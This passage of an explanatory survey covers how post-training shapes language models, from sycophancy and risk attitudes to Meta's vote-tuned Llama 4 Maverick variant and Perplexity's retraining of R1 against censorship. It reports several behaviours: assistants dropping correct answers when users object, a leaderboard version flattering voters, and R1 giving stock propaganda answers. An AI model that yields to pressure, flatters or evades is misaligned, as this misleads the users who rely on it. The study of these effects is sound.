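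The models also chose between pairs of gambles. Wang and colleagues fitted these choices with a standard economic model, in which *U* is the average value of a gamble's outcomes to the chooser and *β* is the chooser's sensitivity to differences in value:

probability of the risky choice = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β*(*U*risky − *U*safe)))

They tried many possible forms of *U* and checked how well the best one predicted choices they had held back. High accuracy means the model chooses by a consistent rule, whether that rule is bold or cautious.

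| Model | Neutral | Bold | Cautious | Choices predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 93.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 73.7 |

Instruction tuning lowered the neutral score by only 2 to 4 points but had a much larger effect on how far the models followed a role. The gap between scores under the bold and cautious prompts grew from 10 to 27 points for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. The instruction-tuned models also followed a more regular rule when gambling.

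The results for the other two models are harder to use. Wang and colleagues call them "RLHF-aligned", meaning trained on human preferences, but one is a model specialized for mathematics and the other is a Llama model trained on R1's output. The researchers also limited every answer to 50 tokens, which leaves a reasoning model little room to reason. R1-Distill's irregular choices may therefore reflect the test more than its attitude to risk.

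In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested preference training more directly by using DPO to train all six models towards chosen risk attitudes, from strong caution to risk-seeking. The trained models made the intended choice in 85 to 98 percent of new gambles, and the base models learned about as well as the assistants. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not have this effect. Training a model to seek risk in gambles also raised its financial risk-taking on another questionnaire, but changed its answers on health, ethics and social life much less.

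### Prompting a base model fairly

A base model has no chat template, so researchers have to choose how to prompt it, and their choice can affect the score. Binz and colleagues gave every model plain transcripts, a natural format for a base model but an unusual one for an assistant. The assistants predicted people's behavior even less well with their own templates, especially in the Qwen3 family, so the plain format didn't create the gap between them and the base models. However, it did make the reasoning models respond without reasoning first. In Wang and colleagues' study, only the instruction-tuned models received chat-style prompts, so part of their greater regularity may come from the format.

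In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by running each model with and without a chat template. They gave base models the template of their instruction-tuned counterparts. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins.

The first is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". A model switches to B only if the claim's *push* toward B is at least as large as the *lead* its own answer had over B, both measured in log-probability. If the lead is 3 and the push is 2, the answer stays the same. Post-training made leads two to twenty times larger, so assistants switched less often even when the push was just as large. The base models already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable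 stranger. Yao and colleagues compared the influence of claims in ten pairs, and the same claim had more influence before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases.

The second is giving way when the user objects. After the model answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. The released assistants abandoned more than half of the answers they had held loosely and between 6 and 52 percent of those they had held most firmly. Base models are hard to test in conversation, and the results exclude one of them, OLMo 2, because it stopped replying with a letter.

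The study includes two models built on the Llama 3.1 8B base, Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3. When the user suggested a specific wrong answer in the second turn, Llama Instruct gave up nearly all of its firmest answers, while the Tülu 3 checkpoints gave up between a third and three quarters of theirs and the base gave up about half. The tendency to yield thus depends on the post-training recipe as well as on whether a model has had post-training at all.

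### Olmo 3: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero

Olmo 3 makes it possible to compare chat and reasoning models with known training data, but not every version was trained directly from the base. Ettinger and colleagues trained Think and RL-Zero from the base, but started Instruct from the Think model after its SFT stage because this raised an early version's average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8. Instruct's answers stayed short and had no leftover reasoning. Still, a trait that Think and Instruct share could come from that common SFT stage, and only a comparison with the base or RL-Zero can show whether it began earlier.

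Their safety scores differ widely.

| Safety score (higher is safer) | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The 7B Instruct model started from a Think checkpoint, and its own SFT stage raised the score by about 24 points. The Think and Instruct SFT stages used safety prompts from the same three collections, but R1 generated the responses for Think, while the sources for Instruct's data included several GPT models. R1 is less cautious than DeepSeek's chat model, so training on its responses may explain some of Think's lower caution.

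When the Olmo team extended the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, close to the Instruct model's. That training included general chat as well as mathematics and code, so reinforcement learning on checkable problems alone may not produce the same gain.

The versions also differ in how varied their answers are. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 answers to each prompt with 13 Olmo 3 models and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Across 15 tasks, Think kept 38 percent of the base model's variety and Instruct kept 34 percent. The RL-Zero models, which were trained without SFT or DPO, kept 93 percent.

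Think lost most of its variety in SFT, where just two models, R1 and QwQ-32B, had written the responses. Instruct's SFT drew on more sources and raised variety from 38 to 62 percent of the base model's. DPO then lowered it by 23 points. On prompts about contested topics, Think lost 78 percent of the base model's variety. Its answers still contradicted one another, though this could reflect either a range of views or incoherence. Instruct's answers converged in both stance and meaning.

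Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning by inserting an empty thinking block. The answers became worse on many tasks but hardly more varied. The loss of variety therefore came from how training had changed the weights and didn't depend on the model writing out its reasoning.

Attitudes to risk had also diverged by the end of SFT. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles, to the choices of Olmo 3 checkpoints. For explicitly described gambles, one parameter was 0.88 at all three stages of Instruct 7B and between 1.27 and 1.33 for Think 7B. Neither DPO nor reinforcement learning had a systematic effect.

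### Qwen3: two modes in one model

In Alibaba's Qwen3, chat and reasoning are two modes of the same model. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the largest models. The first two taught reasoning, through worked examples and then reinforcement learning. The third mixed examples with and without reasoning, and the fourth applied reinforcement learning to general tasks. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller models, from 0.6B to 14B and the 30B-A3B, learned both modes from the larger ones. The differences between a small Qwen3 model and its base therefore include whatever it learned from the larger models. The 32B model has no public base to compare it with.

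Users turn off thinking in the original Qwen3 models through the chat template, which inserts an empty thinking block. Both modes use the same weights, with the same base, recipe and seed, so a difference between them shows the effect of thinking. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that Qwen's later Thinking-2507 models are separate checkpoints with no such switch, so comparing them with the original Qwen3 also introduces a difference in training.

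Thinking made Qwen3 less safe in the Olmo team's tests. With thinking turned on, the 32B model's safety score fell from 81.6 to 69.0 and the 8B model's from 78.4 to 68.3. The scorers saw only the final answers, so harmful text in the reasoning can't explain the drop. Part of the gap between Olmo's Think and Instruct models may likewise come from thinking during the test. The pattern was reversed in Qwen3-VL, the vision version, where the 8B Thinking model scored 82.9 and its Instruct counterpart 77.7.

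Thinking has a smaller effect on moral verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares the instant and thinking modes of five model families, taking the majority of three answers in each mode. The verdict changed in 9 percent of scenarios for Qwen3.5-397B, 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1 percent for both Claude and Gemini. With only three answers per mode, some of these changes may be due to chance. In all five families, the cited ethical framework changed more often than the verdict.

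Thinking can also make a model interpret language less like people do. People often take "some" to mean "some but not all", but *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking weakened this kind of reading for "some", "or" or both in 30 of 40 open models. Psych-201 includes experiments on the same two words in its language domain, where post-trained models differed most from people. Because Binz and colleagues did not let their models think, their results could understate how far a reasoning model departs from human readings in ordinary use.

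## Llama 4 Maverick: the leaderboard version and the released version

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, a chat model with 400 billion weights, 17 billion of which are active for each token. In its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of the model. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena and now as Arena, ranks models by having people vote between anonymous answers. The rating placed Maverick second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

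The downloadable model was a different version. LMArena tested it, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Both versions of Maverick were general chat assistants, unlike DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which were built for different jobs. Meta had apparently tuned one version to please leaderboard voters, so comparing the two gives an idea of how far such tuning can change a model's manner. This comparison is less reliable than the one between R1 and V3, because Meta never published the experimental version's weights or explained how it made them.

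### How Meta and LMArena explained the two versions

According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta had disclosed in small print that the LMArena version was "optimized for conversationality". A Meta spokesperson then called it a "chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena", and said Meta tries all kinds of custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He blamed uneven quality on services still adjusting their software to run Llama 4.

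On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a developer who writes about language models, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to change its own policies. The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken the existing rules.

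LMArena's rules are now stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a company that wants a score before its model is public to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

### How votes become a rating

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. LMArena then fits a single strength to each model so that the differences in strength predict the votes as well as possible. Two models don't have to meet directly, since each one's results against shared opponents connect them. On the scale that LMArena uses, the ratings *R* of models A and B translate into an expected win rate:

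win rate of A against B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(*R*A − *R*B) ÷ 400))

A rating of 1417 is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings, because the gap between two models' ratings determines how often one is expected to beat the other. Equal ratings give a win rate of 50 percent. A lead of 10 points raises it to 51.4 percent, 100 points to 64 percent and 200 points to 76 percent. So if a model's manner wins it 14 extra votes in every 100 against an otherwise equal opponent, its rating is about 100 points higher than it would be on content alone.

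A fall of 30 places can look more dramatic than it is, because under this formula a model can drop below many rivals by winning only slightly fewer of its contests. The Decoder pointed out that the differences between neighbouring models were often marginal, and that some older systems ranked above widely used Claude models.

### How the two versions answered

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured how the two versions differed in manner. They took the prompts and the experimental version's answers that LMArena had published, and ran the same prompts through the released Maverick. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as enthusiasm or formal language, or whether the trait applied to both or neither.

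Their score for each trait, called *strength*, multiplies the share of pairs in which the judge picked a side by its agreement beyond chance with a rule that always picks the experimental version. Because chance agreement is set at one half, this simplifies to:

strength = share of pairs where the experimental answer shows the trait more − share where the released answer does

A strength of 1 would mean that the experimental version showed the trait more in every pair, and −1 would mean that the released version did.

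| Trait | Strength for the experimental version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| More active engagement with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Closer to the requested output format | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

So the experimental version was wordier in at least 97 percent of pairs. The score measures how consistently the answers differed, not by how much, so a slightly longer answer counts the same as one ten times longer. The judge is reasonably reliable for such plain traits. On a separate sample, when the judge and the human labelers both considered the trait relevant, they agreed 95 percent of the time about which answer was more verbose and 89 percent of the time about which had more structured formatting.

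The Decoder described the published answers as longer, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. Surge AI, which sells training data and criticizes the leaderboard, gives the example of a user who asked the experimental model what time it was. The model replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis instead of a simple answer. A commenter on the thezvi newsletter found that almost every answer opened by praising the question, and that answers to simple questions often exceeded 1,000 words. People who disliked the model picked these examples, so they can't show how common such answers were, but they are consistent with the measured differences.

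Findeis and colleagues also analysed 10,000 LMArena conversations from the summer of 2024, well before Llama 4, and found that voters favoured many of the same traits. Voters tended to choose answers with more structure (strength 0.17), more words (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and more confident statements (0.10). They tended to reject answers that were concise or evasive, or that acknowledged their own limits.

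The voters' preferences were much weaker than the difference between the two Mavericks. A mild preference can produce an extreme habit because, if bold text helps in a few contests and rarely hurts, a developer who wants votes has a reason to put it in every answer. The training signal can also exaggerate a preference. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), a study of formatting bias, found that biasing less than 1 percent of the preference data was enough to give a reward model a significant bias towards a format. R1's largest gains in judged comparisons likewise came in the stage that added preference rewards.

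The two versions differ much more in manner than in refusals or values. The experimental version's strength was only −0.07 for an evasive tone and −0.03 for admitting its limits. But ordinary arena prompts rarely give a model reason to refuse, so these small numbers don't show that the two versions would handle dangerous requests the same way.

### Correcting the rating for style

LMArena already had a method for separating the effect of presentation from the rest of an answer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the calculation that turns votes into ratings: the length of the answers and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature is a relative difference between the two answers. For length, it is:

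*z* = (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

A difference of 20 tokens hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where *z* is 0.02 in size. Between answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33. The calculation then estimates each model's strength *β* together with the weight *γ* that voters give to the feature:

probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*β*A − *β*B + *γz*)))

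Suppose, with invented numbers, that *γ* is 1 and A writes 900 tokens where B writes 300. Then *z* is 0.5, and A should win 62 percent of the votes even if the models are equally strong. If A does win 62 percent, the corrected calculation gives the two models the same rating, because length accounts for the whole lead. Without the correction, A would be rated 87 points higher. In the real data, length mattered much more than the other features.

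With style control, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, and its rating dropped 110 points to 1307. The change in rank is easier to interpret than the change in rating, because style control recalculates every model's rating.

The experimental version fell only to fifth place after the style correction, which is puzzling because the released version placed 32nd. If the two versions had differed only in style, and the correction had removed all of style's effect, they should have ranked close together. The comparison is rough, because the 32nd place seems to come from the ordinary, uncorrected ranking. Still, the fifth place suggests either that the correction missed much of what voters liked or that the experimental version's answers were also better in substance.

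Some evidence suggests that the correction missed part of the style, since its four features don't include emojis, cheerfulness or praise. After Arena added the number of emojis and each answer's tone, scored by a model on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 dropped in rank, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, a margin equivalent to 100 rating points. That is a raw win rate, and the models that write cheerfully may also be better in other ways.

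Style control can also remove too much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and that their method can't fully separate the two. The method also estimates one weight for length across all models, so it removes the average benefit of a long answer rather than the benefit Maverick got from its own. The three places Maverick lost therefore don't measure how much its manner helped it.

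### Choosing among private variants

A developer can also please voters by testing several finished models and choosing the one they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 anonymous Meta models on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for images. LMArena let companies test variants privately and did not require them to publish every score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Cohere began the study after noticing that LMArena was showing one of its models less often than competitors' models.

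Their argument is statistical. A measured rating is partly skill and partly luck, since it depends on which prompts and voters a model happened to get. If a company tests *N* variants and reports the highest score, the result is on average higher than the score of a variant picked at random:

average of the highest of *N* scores > average of a single score

If 27 identical models were each rated with a standard error of 11 points, the highest rating would, by luck alone, be about 22 points above their true rating on average.

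Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale with real votes. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B model under different names, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although the paper's summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants.

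Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, an amount they had chosen arbitrarily. It calculated that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each and disappears as new votes come in after release. It also correctly pointed out that the scores of the identical copies lay within each other's margins of error. But this doesn't answer the argument, because a company that reports only its highest score benefits from exactly this kind of error. Fresh votes are a better answer. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

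Fresh votes remove only the part of a variant's advantage that came from luck. If the variants really differ in manner, the company will keep the one that voters like best, and its advantage will last. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena defended this as "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. A critic of the experimental Maverick's style might dispute whether quick votes capture what users want, which the statistics can't settle.

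This kind of selection can change a released model's character without further training. A company with 27 variants, some terse and some effusive, could end up with an effusive model by choosing the one voters preferred. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so nobody outside Meta knows whether the experimental Maverick scored highest among such variants or how the others behaved.

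The companies also receive data from these tests, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning from none to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that the result doesn't show what human voters would prefer, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge. Even so, the experiment shows that training on arena data can improve a model's score on a similar test much more than its performance elsewhere.

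### Whether training explains the difference

The two Mavericks most likely differ because the experimental version was tuned for votes. LMArena and Meta both described that version as customized for chat or human preference, and its traits match what voters reward. A difference that appears in 97 percent of pairs is also hard to attribute to chance variation between two training runs. But this was not a controlled experiment, so the comparison has gaps.

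The claim that the two models share a base rests on Meta's description of the experimental model as a version of Maverick. Nobody outside Meta can check this because the experimental model's weights are unpublished. Even if the base was the same, the two versions could have been trained from it separately, or one could have been made by further training the other.

The training recipe for the experimental version is also unknown. Meta says Maverick in general went through a light round of SFT on harder examples, then reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO to improve response quality and balance intelligence with conversational ability. It doesn't mention a separate recipe for the experimental version. The extra tuning could have involved different preference data, a different reward model or a longer final stage, and each would imply something different about how easily a model's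 manner changes.

The system prompt, rather than training, may explain some of the difference. Arena's current rules let a company choose the system prompt for its model. If Meta supplied one in 2025 that asked for lively, detailed answers with emojis, the released weights could have produced some of the style that voters saw. Testers still found differences when they gave the released model Meta's recommended system prompt, so a missing standard prompt is an unlikely cause, but a special prompt remains possible. Al-Dahle's explanation, that services were still adjusting their software, could account for errors in the released model's answers but not for the other version being so much more effusive.

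Outsiders can't test both versions with the same system prompt, because the experimental model is no longer accessible.

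## Perplexity's R1 1776: retraining a finished model to answer censored questions

In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, the AI search company Perplexity published a retrained version called R1 1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, the aim was to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. Perplexity trained the finished R1 further instead of going back to V3-Base, so R1 1776 started with the skills, manner and refusals that R1 already had.

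Anyone can download R1 and R1 1776, unlike the experimental Maverick, so researchers can compare the original and retrained models directly. Microsoft also retrained R1 for a similar purpose. A change that appears in both retrained models is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, and if only one has a side effect, then it's possible to remove the censorship without causing it.

### How R1 censored its answers

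China requires AI developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values", according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI. *R1dacted* collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, after removing any that three other models flagged as harmful. In 97.3 percent of cases, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. Asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification would surely come. R1 openly refused only the other 2.7 percent, so counting refusals would miss nearly all of the censorship.

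When the researchers translated the questions, R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81.3 percent in Korean and 61.2 percent in Farsi. But they found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects.

Skipping the reasoning does not by itself cause a refusal. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied a smaller model, a 70-billion-weight Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. This model skipped its reasoning in 96 percent of its refusals, but also in some short, harmless answers. When the researchers forced it to skip the reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. But restoring the reasoning usually prevents censorship. *R1dacted* reports that R1 gave full answers to 98 percent of the censored questions when it was made to start reasoning about them, so it evidently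 had a good deal of information that it normally left out of its answers.

R1's answers also depend on which service runs it. *Relative Bias* (2025) found that R1 on DeepSeek's own website answered differently from other models on Chinese topics, but a copy hosted by Amazon did not. DeepSeek's website may add its own filters, but these can't explain all the censorship, because *R1dacted* found it in the downloadable weights too. Hosts may also differ in whether their prompt format makes the model reason before answering.

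### How Perplexity retrained the model

Perplexity had experts identify about 300 topics that China censors. It then built a classifier that recognises text about those topics in several languages, and used it to find some 40,000 user prompts. The company discarded prompts containing personal information. It obtained a factual answer to each of the others, with written reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results.

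*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, *R1dacted* and The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* give the same figures for topics and prompts, but they probably all rely on Perplexity's announcement, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They differ on how Perplexity chose the prompts. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes prompts that the classifier had marked as sensitive with high confidence, while The Decoder describes prompts that had already triggered censored answers. If Perplexity selected them by topic alone, the training data would include questions that R1 already answered properly, and the retraining could have changed those answers too.

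The main gap in this account is where the new answers came from. According to The Decoder, Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of its biggest challenges, but did not disclose where it got them. If another language model wrote them, R1 1776 may have picked up that model's opinions along with the facts.

In an example from eWeek, a technology news site, both models were asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 avoided the question and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a detailed financial analysis that mentioned possible Chinese retaliation through export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

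### What the tests measured

Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 prompts in several languages. Human annotators and judge models checked whether each answer was evasive or overly sanitised. They rated about 85 percent of R1's answers as censored, compared with 73 percent for V3, 5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1 percent for o3-mini and none for GPT-4o or R1 1776. If a model evades none of 1,000 prompts, its true rate on similar prompts is very probably below 0.3 percent. But these prompts covered topics that Perplexity already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about topics missing from its list.

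Outside tests provide a check on these figures. *R1dacted* put its questions to R1 1776 as well as V3. SpeechMap, a non-profit project, asked several Chinese models 50 sensitive questions in three languages and had an AI model classify each answer as complete, evasive or a refusal. China Media Project (2025) reported the results.

| Answers censored or incomplete (%) | V3 | R1 | R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|---|
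| Perplexity, several languages | 73 | 85 | 0 |
| *R1dacted*, English | 13.4 | 100 | 0 |
| SpeechMap, Chinese | 48 | 70 | not tested |

R1's 100 percent in *R1dacted* follows from the choice of questions, and V3's results vary widely because the tests used different languages, questions and definitions of censorship. *R1dacted* counted only stock answers and refusals, while Perplexity also counted answers that were too sanitised. Differences like these can't explain the change from R1 to R1 1776, which was nearly total in both tests.

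Perplexity also compared the two models on general knowledge, reading comprehension and mathematics. Their scores differed by a few tenths of a point, except on AIME, where R1 scored 80.96 percent and R1 1776 scored 79.8. R1 also scored 79.8 in DeepSeek's own test, so two tests of the same model can differ by this much.

### Censorship that returned after compression

Rager and colleagues wrote a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss, instead of relying on a fixed list. It gets the model to name sensitive topics, tries six requests about each and records a topic as refused if the model declines at least half. It then uses each refused topic as a starting point for finding more.

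They used this program on the smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776, which descends from Llama rather than from V3-Base. At full precision, the model refused none of the Chinese political topics. They then tested a version with its weights rounded to 8 bits, a common way to save memory called *quantization*. This version refused ten groups of topics, including human rights, Taiwan and the Chinese political system. When asked about Tiananmen Square, it skipped its reasoning and refused, as R1 had.

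Rounding the weights can't teach a model anything about Chinese politics, so the refusals must have survived the retraining in some form, held back by a margin small enough for rounding to remove. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but served customers the rounded one through its API, the interface that other software uses. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. *R1dacted* found no censorship when it tested R1 1776 through the same API, but it used a fixed set of questions, and the model's size or the date of the test may also have differed.

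### A second child: Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft released its own retrained R1 in April 2025. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the company wanted to make the model answer censored questions and to make it safer. Microsoft compared the result with both R1 and R1 1776.

| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | About 40,000 on censored topics | About 350,000 on topics with reported biases, and 110,000 on safety |
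| Source of the answers | Not disclosed | R1 itself |
| Censored prompts answered | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of those answers | Lower | Higher |
| Mathematics in Chinese | Much worse than R1 | No such drop |
| Harmful answers | More than MAI-DS-R1 | Fewer than R1 or R1 1776 |

The test used 3,300 censored prompts in 11 languages, which makes it the broadest test of R1 1776 outside English. Microsoft writes in its summary that its model "blocked" 99.3 percent of them, but evidently means that the model answered them. Two quite different training sets thus had almost the same effect on censorship.

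Microsoft used R1 to write both the reasoning and the answers in its training data. Microsoft didn't need a less censored model for this, which is further evidence that R1 already had the knowledge to answer but withheld it.

The drop in performance on Chinese-language mathematics is the clearest sign that Perplexity's retraining changed more than the censorship it targeted. The four public benchmarks Perplexity used are in English, so they could not have revealed the drop. The cause is unknown, but Microsoft's model did not have the same drop, so removing the censorship doesn't have to damage mathematical ability.

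The retraining may also have changed R1 1776's refusals in general. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that further fine-tuning can weaken a public model's safety protections. On 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, Microsoft's model did better than both R1 and R1 1776, as expected after training on 110,000 safety examples. But this comparison doesn't show whether R1 1776 is less safe than R1.

Rager and colleagues found that the smaller R1 refused requests about drugs, academic dishonesty, workplace issues and environmental destruction. The rounded version of R1 1776 refused none of these, even though it still censored Chinese politics. The retraining may therefore have loosened refusals that had nothing to do with China. However, the search can miss topics. On Tülu 3, whose safety training data is public, it found 31 of the 36 topics the model had learned to refuse.

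None of these tests compares the models' tone. Perplexity wrote its training examples to resemble R1's reasoning, which should have limited any change in manner. Both sets of weights are public, so researchers could check this with the forced choices between traits that Maiya and colleagues used.

### Did one slant replace another?

Perplexity describes R1 1776's answers as unbiased, accurate and factual. *R1dacted* tested this claim by having two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, choose the more accurate of R1's and R1 1776's answers to 600 of the paper's questions. GPT-4.1 chose R1's answer 58 percent of the time and o3 did so 62.5 percent of the time. With 600 questions, chance would rarely move either figure more than four points from 50. GPT-4.1 also judged R1's answer closer to that of o3-mini-high, another OpenAI model, in 70 percent of comparisons. The researchers treated o3-mini-high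 as relatively unbiased on China and suggested that R1 1776 might still be biased.

For this comparison, the researchers prompted R1 to reason first. Ordinary users would have received stock answers to the same questions, so the result doesn't mean that R1 informed its users better than R1 1776 did. It does suggest that the retraining made the model less accurate than R1 could be when it answered freely.

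The evidence for a new political slant is weaker. In one published answer, R1 1776 wrongly called the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy that he had only signed. Both errors exaggerate his role in opposing the government, which a slant against China could explain. But they could also be ordinary mistakes that language models make about lesser-known people, and a single answer can't show a pattern.

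Agreement with an American model is also a doubtful measure of neutrality. In 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, a study of ten commercial models, most of them American. According to Fortune (2026), the models refused 34 percent of requests for material criticising the governments of countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 percent for freer countries. *Model Audit* gives similar refusal rates on prompts about political leaders for a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro (22.5 percent), and an American one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (23.8 percent).

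A model can also answer every question and still mislead. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, summarises a 2026 experiment in which Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent of 145 political questions. When they answered, they sometimes disputed the premise, left out key information or invented facts. R1 1776's perfect score for answering therefore doesn't show whether its answers are fair.

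A better test would record which side each error favours. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) did something similar with R1, checking 1,200 answers per language for anti-American bias. It found this bias in 5 percent of answers in Simplified Chinese, 2.4 percent in Traditional Chinese and 0.4 percent in English. Running the same questions on R1 1776, and checking the answers for bias against China as well, would show whether retraining had removed the slant or reversed it.

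### Where the censorship came from

R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 show that developers can change a narrow disposition after a model's original training is complete. DeepSeek itself moved R1 in the opposite direction in Chinese. In SpeechMap's test, the share of complete answers in Chinese fell from 30 percent for the original R1 to 2 percent (one question) for the version released in May 2025. In English, the new version was slightly more open.

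The retraining doesn't show which stage of R1's training produced the censorship. V3's lower rate suggests that R1's own post-training added to it. Very little data would have been enough. *R1dacted* describes an experiment in which a small Qwen model was fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 95.5 percent of new questions about Taiwan. The censorship also spread to other Chinese political topics, and the model began skipping its reasoning on some science questions.

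If so few examples can produce censorship, the 800,000 samples from the third stage of R1's training may have contained hardly any. DeepSeek also trained six smaller models on a collection of about that size, and they censored at most 0.3 percent of the *R1dacted* questions. This would suggest that R1's censorship came from its final stage of reinforcement learning. But Rager and colleagues found that one of the six, the 70-billion-weight Llama, refused a wide range of Chinese political topics. The two studies prompted the model differently, but the conflict is still unexplained, so the third stage remains a possible source.

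Pretraining could have contributed too. Waight and Yang (2026) found that state-coordinated media in training data can influence the answers of models that the state doesn't regulate. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is not permanent, but also not a separate layer that can be removed to reveal a neutral model. The return of refusals after quantization is consistent with this. Giving the same questions to R1-Zero, whose weights are public, would show how much of the censorship was present without example responses or preference training.

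## Which stage of training sets a model's expressed values

R1's censorship could have come from several stages of its training, and tests of the finished model can't separate them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models and testing them at intervals during training. They started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They trained copies of each on different SFT data and then applied different kinds of preference optimization. They concluded that SFT sets the positions a model takes on contested questions, and that ordinary preference optimization rarely changes them. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but the second is overstated, because some of their own figures show sizeable changes after SFT.

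### Measuring a change in stance

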